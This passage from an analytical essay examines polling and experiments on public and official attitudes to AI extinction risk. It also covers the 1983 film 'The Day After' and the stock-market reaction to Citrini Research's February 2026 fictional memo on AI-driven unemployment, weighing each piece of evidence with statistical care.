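The AP-NORC question doesn't mention extinction, and people answered as they did for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, although he also mentioned *The Terminator*. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, worried that AI would make people lazy and weaken their personal connections, but she said its speed "doesn't really bother me".

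Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults to replicate and extend YouGov's work. It estimated that 9 per cent of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within 50. It also found that 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all, while 46 per cent told YouGov in the same month that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. "Concerned" can mean that someone expects an event or only that they think it would be terrible.

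YouGov tested some of these problems after complaints about its first survey, which had asked about a pause in AI development just before the extinction question and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A week later YouGov asked 1,000 people about extinction first, listed AI with eight other possible causes, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The result was again 46 per cent, so the earlier questions had probably not inflated the first result by much.

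People are more likely to say they are worried about a danger when asked about it specifically. Early in a YouGov survey, 43 per cent said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. When YouGov then named specific causes, 46 per cent were concerned about AI and 66 per cent about nuclear weapons. YouGov compared this result, in which more people worried about a single cause of extinction than about extinction from any cause, to the conjunction fallacy.

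YouGov also randomly assigned each of the 1,000 people one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 per cent with no arguments, 61 per cent when the question mentioned the technology leaders' fears, and 60 per cent when it also mentioned their critics. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the margin of error for the difference between any two versions is about seven and a half points, and the test could easily have missed a real effect of five points.

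How pollsters recruit people may also affect the results. ABC's poll used a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling, while YouGov's respondents volunteer to take surveys online. These volunteers may use AI more than other people do. In April 2023, 63 per cent of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never did, so a panel with too many AI users would have overstated public concern.

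Politico also asked its questions in five other countries, so the wording, at least, was constant. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that in each of the six countries, between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12 per cent thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed, compared with 17 per cent in the United States.

### Believing without caring

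The Argument's poll also asked voters to choose their two most important issues, and only 6 per cent chose AI. Although 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, a quarter of all voters thought so and did not choose AI as a top issue. That leaves only about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and chose AI.

The same figures imply that about two-thirds of the voters who chose AI did not think extinction was likely. They presumably had jobs, children or electricity bills in mind. A candidate trying to appeal to people who already voted on AI would have done better to talk about those issues.

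Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs thought that the danger from AI stays theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. Jain compared it to abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make voters care about AI in the same way. On this view, an essay or scenario can do little by itself to make voters care about AI, but it may determine how they interpret a crisis when one comes.

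Another explanation is that many people who tell a pollster extinction is likely don't quite mean it. In YouGov's test in April 2023, a quarter of Americans said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. A campaigner who counts everyone in the 27 per cent as a potential supporter is probably including many people who thought about the question for only a few seconds.

In November's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. That figure can't be compared with the 6 per cent in The Argument's poll, because voters could call any number of issues major in the exit poll but could pick only two top issues in The Argument's. AI probably did become more important to voters that autumn, as Josh Gottheimer's conversations with other parents suggest, but measuring the change would require asking The Argument's question again.

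Neither party had much to gain from the issue just before the election. In ABC's poll, 26 per cent of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 49 per cent trusted neither. Two-thirds of Americans, and 54 per cent of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, so a politician of either party could have supported new rules without defying most of their own voters.

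About half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they said, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

### What officials think

Surveys of officials could show whether a warning persuaded the officials themselves or only worried their voters. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Most officials supported government oversight, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but Republican support rose noticeably between the two surveys. The open letters also appeared in that period, so the surveys can't separate their effect from ChatGPT's. Mayors and county officials also don't decide how companies train advanced models.

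National legislators are harder to survey because there are few of them, many refuse, and an aide may fill in the form. Those who reply may also be unusually interested in the subject. Suppose 100 of a country's 500 legislators are worried about extinction, and 20 of them return a questionnaire, as do 40 of the other 400. A third of the replies then come from worried legislators, who make up only a fifth of the legislature. More replies would not correct this if the two groups kept replying at the same rates.

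Legislators' public statements differ from voters' poll answers, at least in emphasis. In the September Reuters poll, 73 per cent of Americans thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Yet the Speaker of the House rejected an emergency session on AI because of China. In the parliamentary speeches on AI and work that Chueri and Törnberg studied, legislators proposed promoting AI more often than restricting it.

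Part of this difference may arise because some officials are cautious about saying what they believe, like the Trump officials who wanted more done about safety but kept quiet. An anonymous survey that asked legislators and their senior staff the Reuters question could show how common that was.

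## Experiments on readers and audiences

When a researcher randomly chooses who reads a warning, the readers and non-readers should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in their later answers is probably an effect of the text. Pollsters had no such comparison in September 2026, when most Americans heard about Coxon, Amodei and Hugging Face in the same few weeks. But most experiments on AI risk were limited because they used short texts and paid volunteers, and asked for opinions soon after the reading.

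### Headlines about extinction

Critics of the 2023 letters feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

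Participants in three groups each read five headlines with the opening lines of the stories. One group read about catastrophe, another about present harms, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

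The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and the adjusted values account for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
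| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
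| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe. Average worry rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had stayed where they were. Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

Only one result in the table supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is compatible with a fall of up to 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance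 even if the headlines had no effect.

The capability question is less reliable than the others because its wording, "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, combines how likely AI is to cause the harm with whether it could. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added the separate questions.

Their experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make a person care much less about biased software. They provide much less evidence about governments, whose money and staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes was careful about this too, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically"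 at the expense of present ones. A more direct experiment would have half of a group of officials read about extinction, then ask all of them to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of harm.

### Longer warnings and single arguments

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts. Their main question was whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, such as saying that it thinks or decides. They randomly assigned 718 Americans to read neutral articles with or without such language, and the language made little or no difference to readers' opinions.

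The researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet to check whether reading could change opinions at all in one sitting. The packet contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms, including one that compared the future power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

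Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The evidence favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for views of AI's effect on society, and by 37 to 1 for safety testing. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change. The result for loss of human control, the question closest to most warnings about extinction, was inconclusive.

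The 37 to 1 finding on safety testing is weaker than it looks. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions were ones people tend to answer more doubtfully, confidence would appear to fall whatever they had read. Comparing these readers with those who read the neutral articles would solve the problem, because both groups answered the same questions. For this packet, though, the researchers only compared readers' later answers with their earlier ones.

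Describing a danger in more detail doesn't necessarily make people more worried about it. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. A random half read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence concluded with the possible end of all life on Earth.

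The people who read the long versions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. The study was too small to establish Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, the margin of error would be about 0.17, and the true effect could be as large as 0.3, which would match the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. Both groups read about the same 16 dangers, so the comparison measured the effect of the added detail, not of the warning itself.

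The study also measured general concern at the start and the end, but the report gives no figure for the change. People who were more worried about one AI problem tended to be more worried about the others (the average correlation was 0.48), which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that one worry need not displace another. Of the 16 problems, misinformation ranked first and superintelligence thirteenth.

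AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a less formal test, which the research group called "scrappy". In four polls of about 570 Americans in total, participants gave their p(doom), read one argument that AI was dangerous, and gave it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 per cent.

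The researchers included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the ten real arguments, two of which did less than the control to raise people's estimates. Some of the change in every group's estimates must therefore have come from carelessness, or from people giving the answer they thought the pollsters wanted.

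In the first, much smaller poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it (21 versus 7). Most of the other experiments showed people only one side. Outside a survey, people who read a warning about extinction often see a rebuttal the same day, as Coxon's readers did.

The argument that experts are worried did worst, which is surprising because the 2023 extinction statement relies almost entirely on it. One reader of the post suggested that the argument may have reassured people, since it cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent, while the typical participant had started at 11 per cent. ControlAI's briefers show legislators a list of famous names instead, and this result is only weak evidence about how well that works.

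### Dates, crises and imagined futures

No published experiment seems to have given *AI 2027* to one group of readers and a different text to another, but several studies have tested parts of what such a scenario does.

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults, tested whether the predicted date of AI job losses affects people's views. Three groups were told that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and were compared with a control group. According to UC Merced's summary, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read about rapid development expected automation somewhat sooner, and concern about unemployment rose modestly across the three groups taken together. Their views on policy hardly changed.

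This result is a bad sign for writers who hope that predicting a near date will make the public demand action. But the experiment took place in March 2024 and was about jobs. A prediction that everyone will be dead by 2030 might have a different effect, and so might the same prediction about jobs if people read it after the new coding agents of 2026 came out.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, asked 42 members of the site's Telegram channel to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first had to imagine being the American president and hearing that China had made a breakthrough in AI. The title suggests that this made them more hopeful about cooperation, the opposite of what critics of Aschenbrenner feared from such stories. But with about 21 people in each group, chance could easily produce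 this result. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 15 points. Members of a LessWrong channel had also probably thought about such a crisis many times before.

Writers also use scenarios to make a distant danger feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives under a future policy, with an AI system suggesting concrete details. The topics were cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy. The researchers compared these writers with people who read a standard short story about the same future and with people who wrote about something unrelated.

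Writing the story made the danger feel closer. Compared with the standard story, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for science and 0.38 for satellites, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Compared with unrelated writing, the effects were 0.80 and 0.90. Policy opinions changed less consistently. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect was 0.67 standard deviations for satellites, but only 0.10 and not significant for science funding. This may be because people already had opinions about science funding, while few had any about satellite security. If so, scenarios about AI probably changed more policy opinions in 2023 than they could by late 2026, when voters had heard politicians argue about AI for months.

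### Emails to state legislators

In the best experiment on officials, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the control version only described the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they presented AI as a matter of economic competition or of ethics.

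The researchers counted who clicked on the links and who registered for and attended a webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and a story increased it by 34 per cent. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better than expert information. These increases are relative, so if 30 offices in 1,000 had responded to the control email, about 40 would have responded to the story. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), an account of the same research, reports that legislators in both parties paid as much attention to ethics as to competitiveness.

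A click doesn't show how a politician will vote, and an aide may have clicked instead. The emails were also about AI policy in general. Nobody seems to have sent a text about extinction to randomly chosen officials and then compared what they and other officials believed, said in debates or proposed as law. A group that already briefs legislators could run such an experiment cheaply. ControlAI, for example, could randomly choose which of the politicians willing to meet it get a briefing first, then compare the two groups before briefing the second.

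### A book talk at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people the same questions before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, with no control group. Nate Soares, who was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered Greg Kestin's questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes and the audience's for another 13.

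About 180 people attended the talk. Of these, 129 filled in the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people. They asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent loss of power if companies continued "largely unimpeded".

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, because people had to choose one of seven ranges and it took only a few of them changing range to move the median. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

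| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, which makes sense because they had the most to learn. In the expert row, two people lowered their estimates and eight did not change theirs. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk. People shaken by the talk might have then judged that they had known only "a little" before it, which would produce part of the same pattern.

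The audience was also unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone. Their average estimate before the talk was 50.5 per cent, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. The survey therefore can't show how the talk would have affected a sceptical audience.

People also selected themselves a second time, by choosing whether to answer the second survey. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey were counted as not having changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4 points instead of 6.

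Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Here, the book's title made the hoped-for answer obvious. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure but do not remove it, since people may want to be good listeners even in private. A control group helps if its members also read something that seems to call for a change of mind, such as the music argument.

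The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns to publicise the danger, ran similar tests on American and Dutch participants. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Alexia Georgiadis (2023) asked people to name the events most likely to cause human extinction, both before and after they read a news article or watched a video about AI risk. More people named AI afterwards.

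An open question like this is a better starting point than asking how worried people are about AI, because participants first answer it before anyone has mentioned AI. They answer it again just after spending ten minutes thinking about AI and extinction, when AI would almost certainly come to mind. Georgiadis's test therefore shows that people understood and remembered the material, but it is less informative about how many of them believed it.

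### Fading and action

None of the experiments described here shows what readers thought about AI months later. Research on political advertising suggests that little of the effect would last. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to schedule some of its advertising at random. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect faded within a week or so. If the effect of the Harvard talk halved every week, a rise of 6 points would shrink to less than half a point after a month.

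Stories may influence readers' beliefs for longer than essays do. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found that people believed claims from a story more strongly two weeks after reading it than just afterwards, possibly because they remembered the claims but forgot that they came from fiction. A year after reading *AI 2027*, someone might likewise remember that Chinese spies stole an American model but be unsure whether it happened. Researchers could test whether scenarios have a longer-lasting effect by contacting readers of a scenario and readers of an essay again after six months.

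Evidence about behaviour is equally thin. Hoes and Gilardi asked people in their first experiment to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their published results are mostly about beliefs. Nobody seems to have followed randomly assigned readers to see whether they wrote to a legislator, gave money or voted differently. Writing to a legislator would be the most useful of these to measure, because even one letter per thousand readers, too few to show up in a poll, would be very noticeable in a politician's office.

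### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and survivors slowly die of radiation sickness. Few warnings of any danger have reached so many people at once. The nuclear freeze movement hoped the film would turn the public against President Reagan's arms policy, and his supporters feared it would.

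Researchers had time to prepare surveys before *The Day After* aired, and they found very little change in opinion. William Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, compared national telephone polls from just before and just after the broadcast, and opinions on nuclear policy were almost the same in both. Feldman and Sigelman (1985), in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, interviewed the same people twice and found that the film affected how much they thought about nuclear war more than which policies they supported.

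The surveys may have missed some of the film's effect, because newspapers had discussed it for weeks and the "before" interviews came after much of that publicity. Most Americans also already supported a freeze and knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Viewers heard a response right after the film, when ABC aired an interview in which Secretary of State George Shultz defended the government's policy, and then a debate among experts.

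Reagan had seen the film at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before the public. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

Reagan's private diary is much better evidence than a public statement, and it proves that he saw *The Day After* and was upset by it. But he had already held the conclusion he drew from it for years. In March 1983 he had announced a missile defence programme that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. New American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the film's broadcast, as planned.

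Reagan's tone towards the Soviet Union softened in a speech in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. Some accounts give the film *The Day After* part of the credit. But in autumn 1983 he had also been briefed on the American plans for nuclear war and learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders. The treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The film may have strengthened a fear that Reagan already had, and he was the only American who could order a nuclear attack. A poll of thousands of viewers would not have detected that effect, and historians know how he reacted to the film only because he wrote it down.

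## A scenario and the stock market in February 2026

Few readers record their reactions as Reagan did in his diary. Share prices are a rough substitute, since they move within minutes when investors change their minds. In February 2026, a scenario about AI came out on a Sunday. Many shares fell the next day, and commentators blamed the scenario.

### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research, a small firm founded by James van Geelen, released "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Substack and social media on 22 February. Van Geelen wrote it with Alap Shah. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* describes Shah as an AI entrepreneur and investor in Florida. The main text, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028, in which analysts look back on a crash. Van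 Geelen and Shah presented it as a thought exercise, "a scenario, not a prediction". It is about mass unemployment, not extinction, so it is not about AI risk in the sense most of the other writers use.

In the story, AI coding tools improve so much in late 2025 that by mid-2026 companies can threaten to build their own software instead of renting it. Software firms have to cut their prices, so they lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Other employers of office workers do the same, and at first profits and share prices rise. AI agents then start shopping for people. They compare every price and avoid card fees, which ruins delivery apps, insurers and card companies that relied on customers' habits.

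Professionals who lose their jobs take worse-paid work, which pushes down wages in those jobs, and they spend less. Because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, sales fall sharply, and firms buy still more AI to protect their profits. The memo calls this a loop "with no natural brake". A recession begins in 2027. Software companies default on their loans, the life insurers that had financed those loans get into financial trouble, and lenders begin to doubt that people with excellent credit will repay their mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 per cent below its peak.

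### Monday's trading

On 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 per cent and the Nasdaq composite 1.1 per cent, according to Choe's Associated Press report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026). Choe attributes the falls to President Trump's announcement the previous Saturday that he would raise a new global tariff from 10 to 15 per cent, and to a continuing sell-off of companies that AI might undercut. He does not mention Citrini.

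Bloomberg attributed more of the day's AI sell-off to Citrini. In *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, Vlastelica and Ford wrote that the sell-off began with the scenario. They also listed two later causes: Anthropic's announcement on Monday that its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and the writer Nassim Taleb's warning of bankruptcies among software companies.

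The following table combines their figures and Choe's with closing moves from Barchart's *Stocks finish sharply lower on trade uncertainty and AI disruption fears*.

| Company | Named in the memo | Fall on 23 February | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | Yes | Over 7% | Wider fall in financial shares |
| DoorDash | Yes | Over 6% | None reported |
| Mastercard | Yes | Over 5% | None reported |
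| KKR | Yes | At least 6% | Trouble at a private credit fund |
| Monday.com | Yes | Over 7% | Downgrade by analysts at Jefferies |
| ServiceNow | Yes | Over 3% | None reported |
| IBM | No | 13% | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| Datadog | No | Over 11% | None reported |
| CrowdStrike | No | About 10% | A new Anthropic security tool |
| AppLovin | No | Over 9% | A continuing investigation by regulators |

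Shares in the four companies that the memo does not name fell the most. ServiceNow, the memo's main example of a software firm in decline, fell less than any other company in the table. This pattern is hard to explain if investors were simply acting on what they had read.

Some of the named companies had other problems. KKR lends to and buys private companies, and investors had been selling shares in firms like it since the previous week, when the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, another lender, was restricting withdrawals. Finviz's *Banks, Asset Manager Stocks Plunge On Private Credit Panic* attributes Monday's falls at KKR, Blackstone and Apollo to Blue Owl, which was selling $1.4 billion of assets to repay investors.

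The time of day does not show whether the memo or the tariffs caused the fall either. Before trading opened, S&P 500 futures were down only 0.22 per cent, which Edwards (2026), in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up*, attributed to tariffs. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the index then opened roughly flat and rose briefly before it fell. Both the memo and the tariff increase had been public since the weekend, so prompt investors would have acted on either at the opening. Perhaps many investors only came across the memo that morning. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reported 16 million readers on X, though X counts views rather than readers.

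### An event study of American Express

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price change was unusual. They take perhaps a year of daily returns from before the event and measure how the share normally moves with the market. The *abnormal return* is the share's actual return minus the return that this relation predicts:

AR = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

Here R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the market's. β is how many percentage points the share usually moves when the market moves by one, and α, usually close to zero, is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat.

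At 13:10 in New York that Monday, American Express was down 7.57 per cent and the S&P 500 was down 1.0 per cent, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). If β is 1.2 and α is zero, the usual relation predicts a fall of 1.2 per cent, and the abnormal return is −7.57 + 1.2, or about −6.4 per cent. A β of 1.5 would give −6.1 per cent, so the choice of β matters little. If the share's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the abnormal fall was more than four times that, far too large to be ordinary fluctuation.

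Something unusual therefore happened to American Express, but the calculation does not identify the cause. The result also depends on the comparison. Financial shares as a group were down 3.4 per cent at the time, and subtracting their return one for one shrinks the abnormal return to about −4.2 per cent. That is the better figure if the whole group fell because of Blue Owl. But if the memo helped to drag the group down, subtracting the group's return removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

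AI news makes this harder, because an announcement by one company often moves the shares of others. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) cites the fall in shares of the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer after Anthropic announced a product for legal work. The consultancy warns that ignoring such spillovers can distort estimates of abnormal returns. The COBOL announcement could likewise have moved the shares of companies other than IBM. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) proposes an event study of news about what AI agents can do. Some of Monday's price falls would support its hypothesis as well as they support a Citrini effect.

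Event studies are most convincing when they average many events on different dates, because unrelated news then tends to cancel out. A study of one day can't average out other news this way, and adding more companies helps less than it seems to, because shares that fall together on one Monday aren't separate tests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) covers the releases of actual products, the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, but still calls its account of why some shares fell more than others an interpretation and not a causal finding.

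AI sell-offs were also common that month. On 12 February, ten days before the memo, the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm (Choe, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, 2026). On 27 February an index of bank shares lost 4.9 per cent because of worries about AI and private credit (Bloomberg, *Bank Shares Walloped by More AI and 'Cockroach' Credit Woes*, 2026). Almost any alarming essay published that month had a good chance of appearing just before a bad day. If an essay appeared every weekend and had no effect, and the market fell by 1 per cent on one Monday in ten, about five essays a year would still seem to have caused a fall.

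The best evidence that the memo affected share prices is the mixture of companies that fell. Neither tariffs nor COBOL explains why a food delivery app lost 6 per cent on the same day as two card companies. The memo connects these companies, and one of DoorDash's founders replied to it on X that day. The memo probably lowered the prices of some delivery and payment shares. There is much less reason to think that it moved the whole market, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

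The alarm eased quickly. The VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect, had risen 12.9 per cent by early Monday afternoon but fell almost 7 per cent on Tuesday, according to Kass (2026) in *Daily Diary*.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners even though the broadcast included announcements that it was a drama. Some historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, and they may have done the same with the panic of February 2026.

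### Where the spending goes

Economists objected mainly to what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) replied that total output always equals total spending by consumers, investors, government and foreign buyers. If output rises while consumers spend less, one of the others must be spending more. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with the same founder as the hedge fund that later bought most of Aschenbrenner's shares. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) likewise argued that the new output "has to go somewhere".

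In the memo, labour's share of national income falls from 56 to 46 per cent. If people spend 80 per cent of income from wages and 20 per cent of income from capital, consumption falls from 53.6 to 47.6 per cent of output. Other spending would have to rise by 6 per cent of output to make up the difference. Citadel Securities put investment in AI at about $650 billion a year, or 2 per cent of American output. The largest data-centre companies spend hardly more than that in the memo, $600 billion to $800 billion a year, which is too little to fill the gap.

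Citadel Securities is therefore right that output could not keep growing in such a world unless somebody else spent a great deal more. But the memo also describes a recession, with two quarters of falling output by mid-2027, which is consistent with accounting rules. The memo is inconsistent only when it later claims that "the output is still there". Citadel Securities considers a long contraction very unlikely, but accepts that one is possible if wages fall and investment, government transfers and exports don't make up the difference.

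It also describes a limit on automation that the memo leaves out. If firms everywhere replace workers with AI, demand for computing power rises and so does its price, until some workers are cheaper than AI again. Van Geelen and Shah assumed that AI would keep getting cheaper. They also argued that a recession would not slow its adoption, because firms would be cutting their total costs. In their example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million.

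They had anticipated the other common objection, that new technology has always created new jobs. They answered that people had to do those new jobs, whereas AI is getting better at the work that displaced employees would move into. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, thought they had generalised from a handful of software companies to an economy with 160 million workers, about half of whom do not do white-collar work even by the memo's figures.

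*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a similar spiral mathematically, with three possible results. If new tasks for people appear faster than AI takes over old ones, labour's share of income holds up. If they appear more slowly, that share falls and settles at a lower level, or collapses if AI improves faster than a certain threshold. Chen calls the model a stress test, not a forecast. Citrini and its critics disagree largely about which of the three cases is realistic, which can't be determined from one day of share prices.

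According to *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that AI as capable as the memo assumes would soon lead to superintelligence, and that mortgages would then no longer be a concern.

### The official response

Within about two days, Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, dismissed the scenario as "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* adds that he was answering a question from Bloomberg. Officials this senior rarely respond to a text so quickly. The fall in share prices, whether or not the memo caused it, probably prompted the question and so brought the memo to the government's attention.

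It did not change the government's position. In January Yared's council had published a report that compared the possible effects of AI to those of the Industrial Revolution and supported Trump's policies (Nextgov, *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*, 2026).

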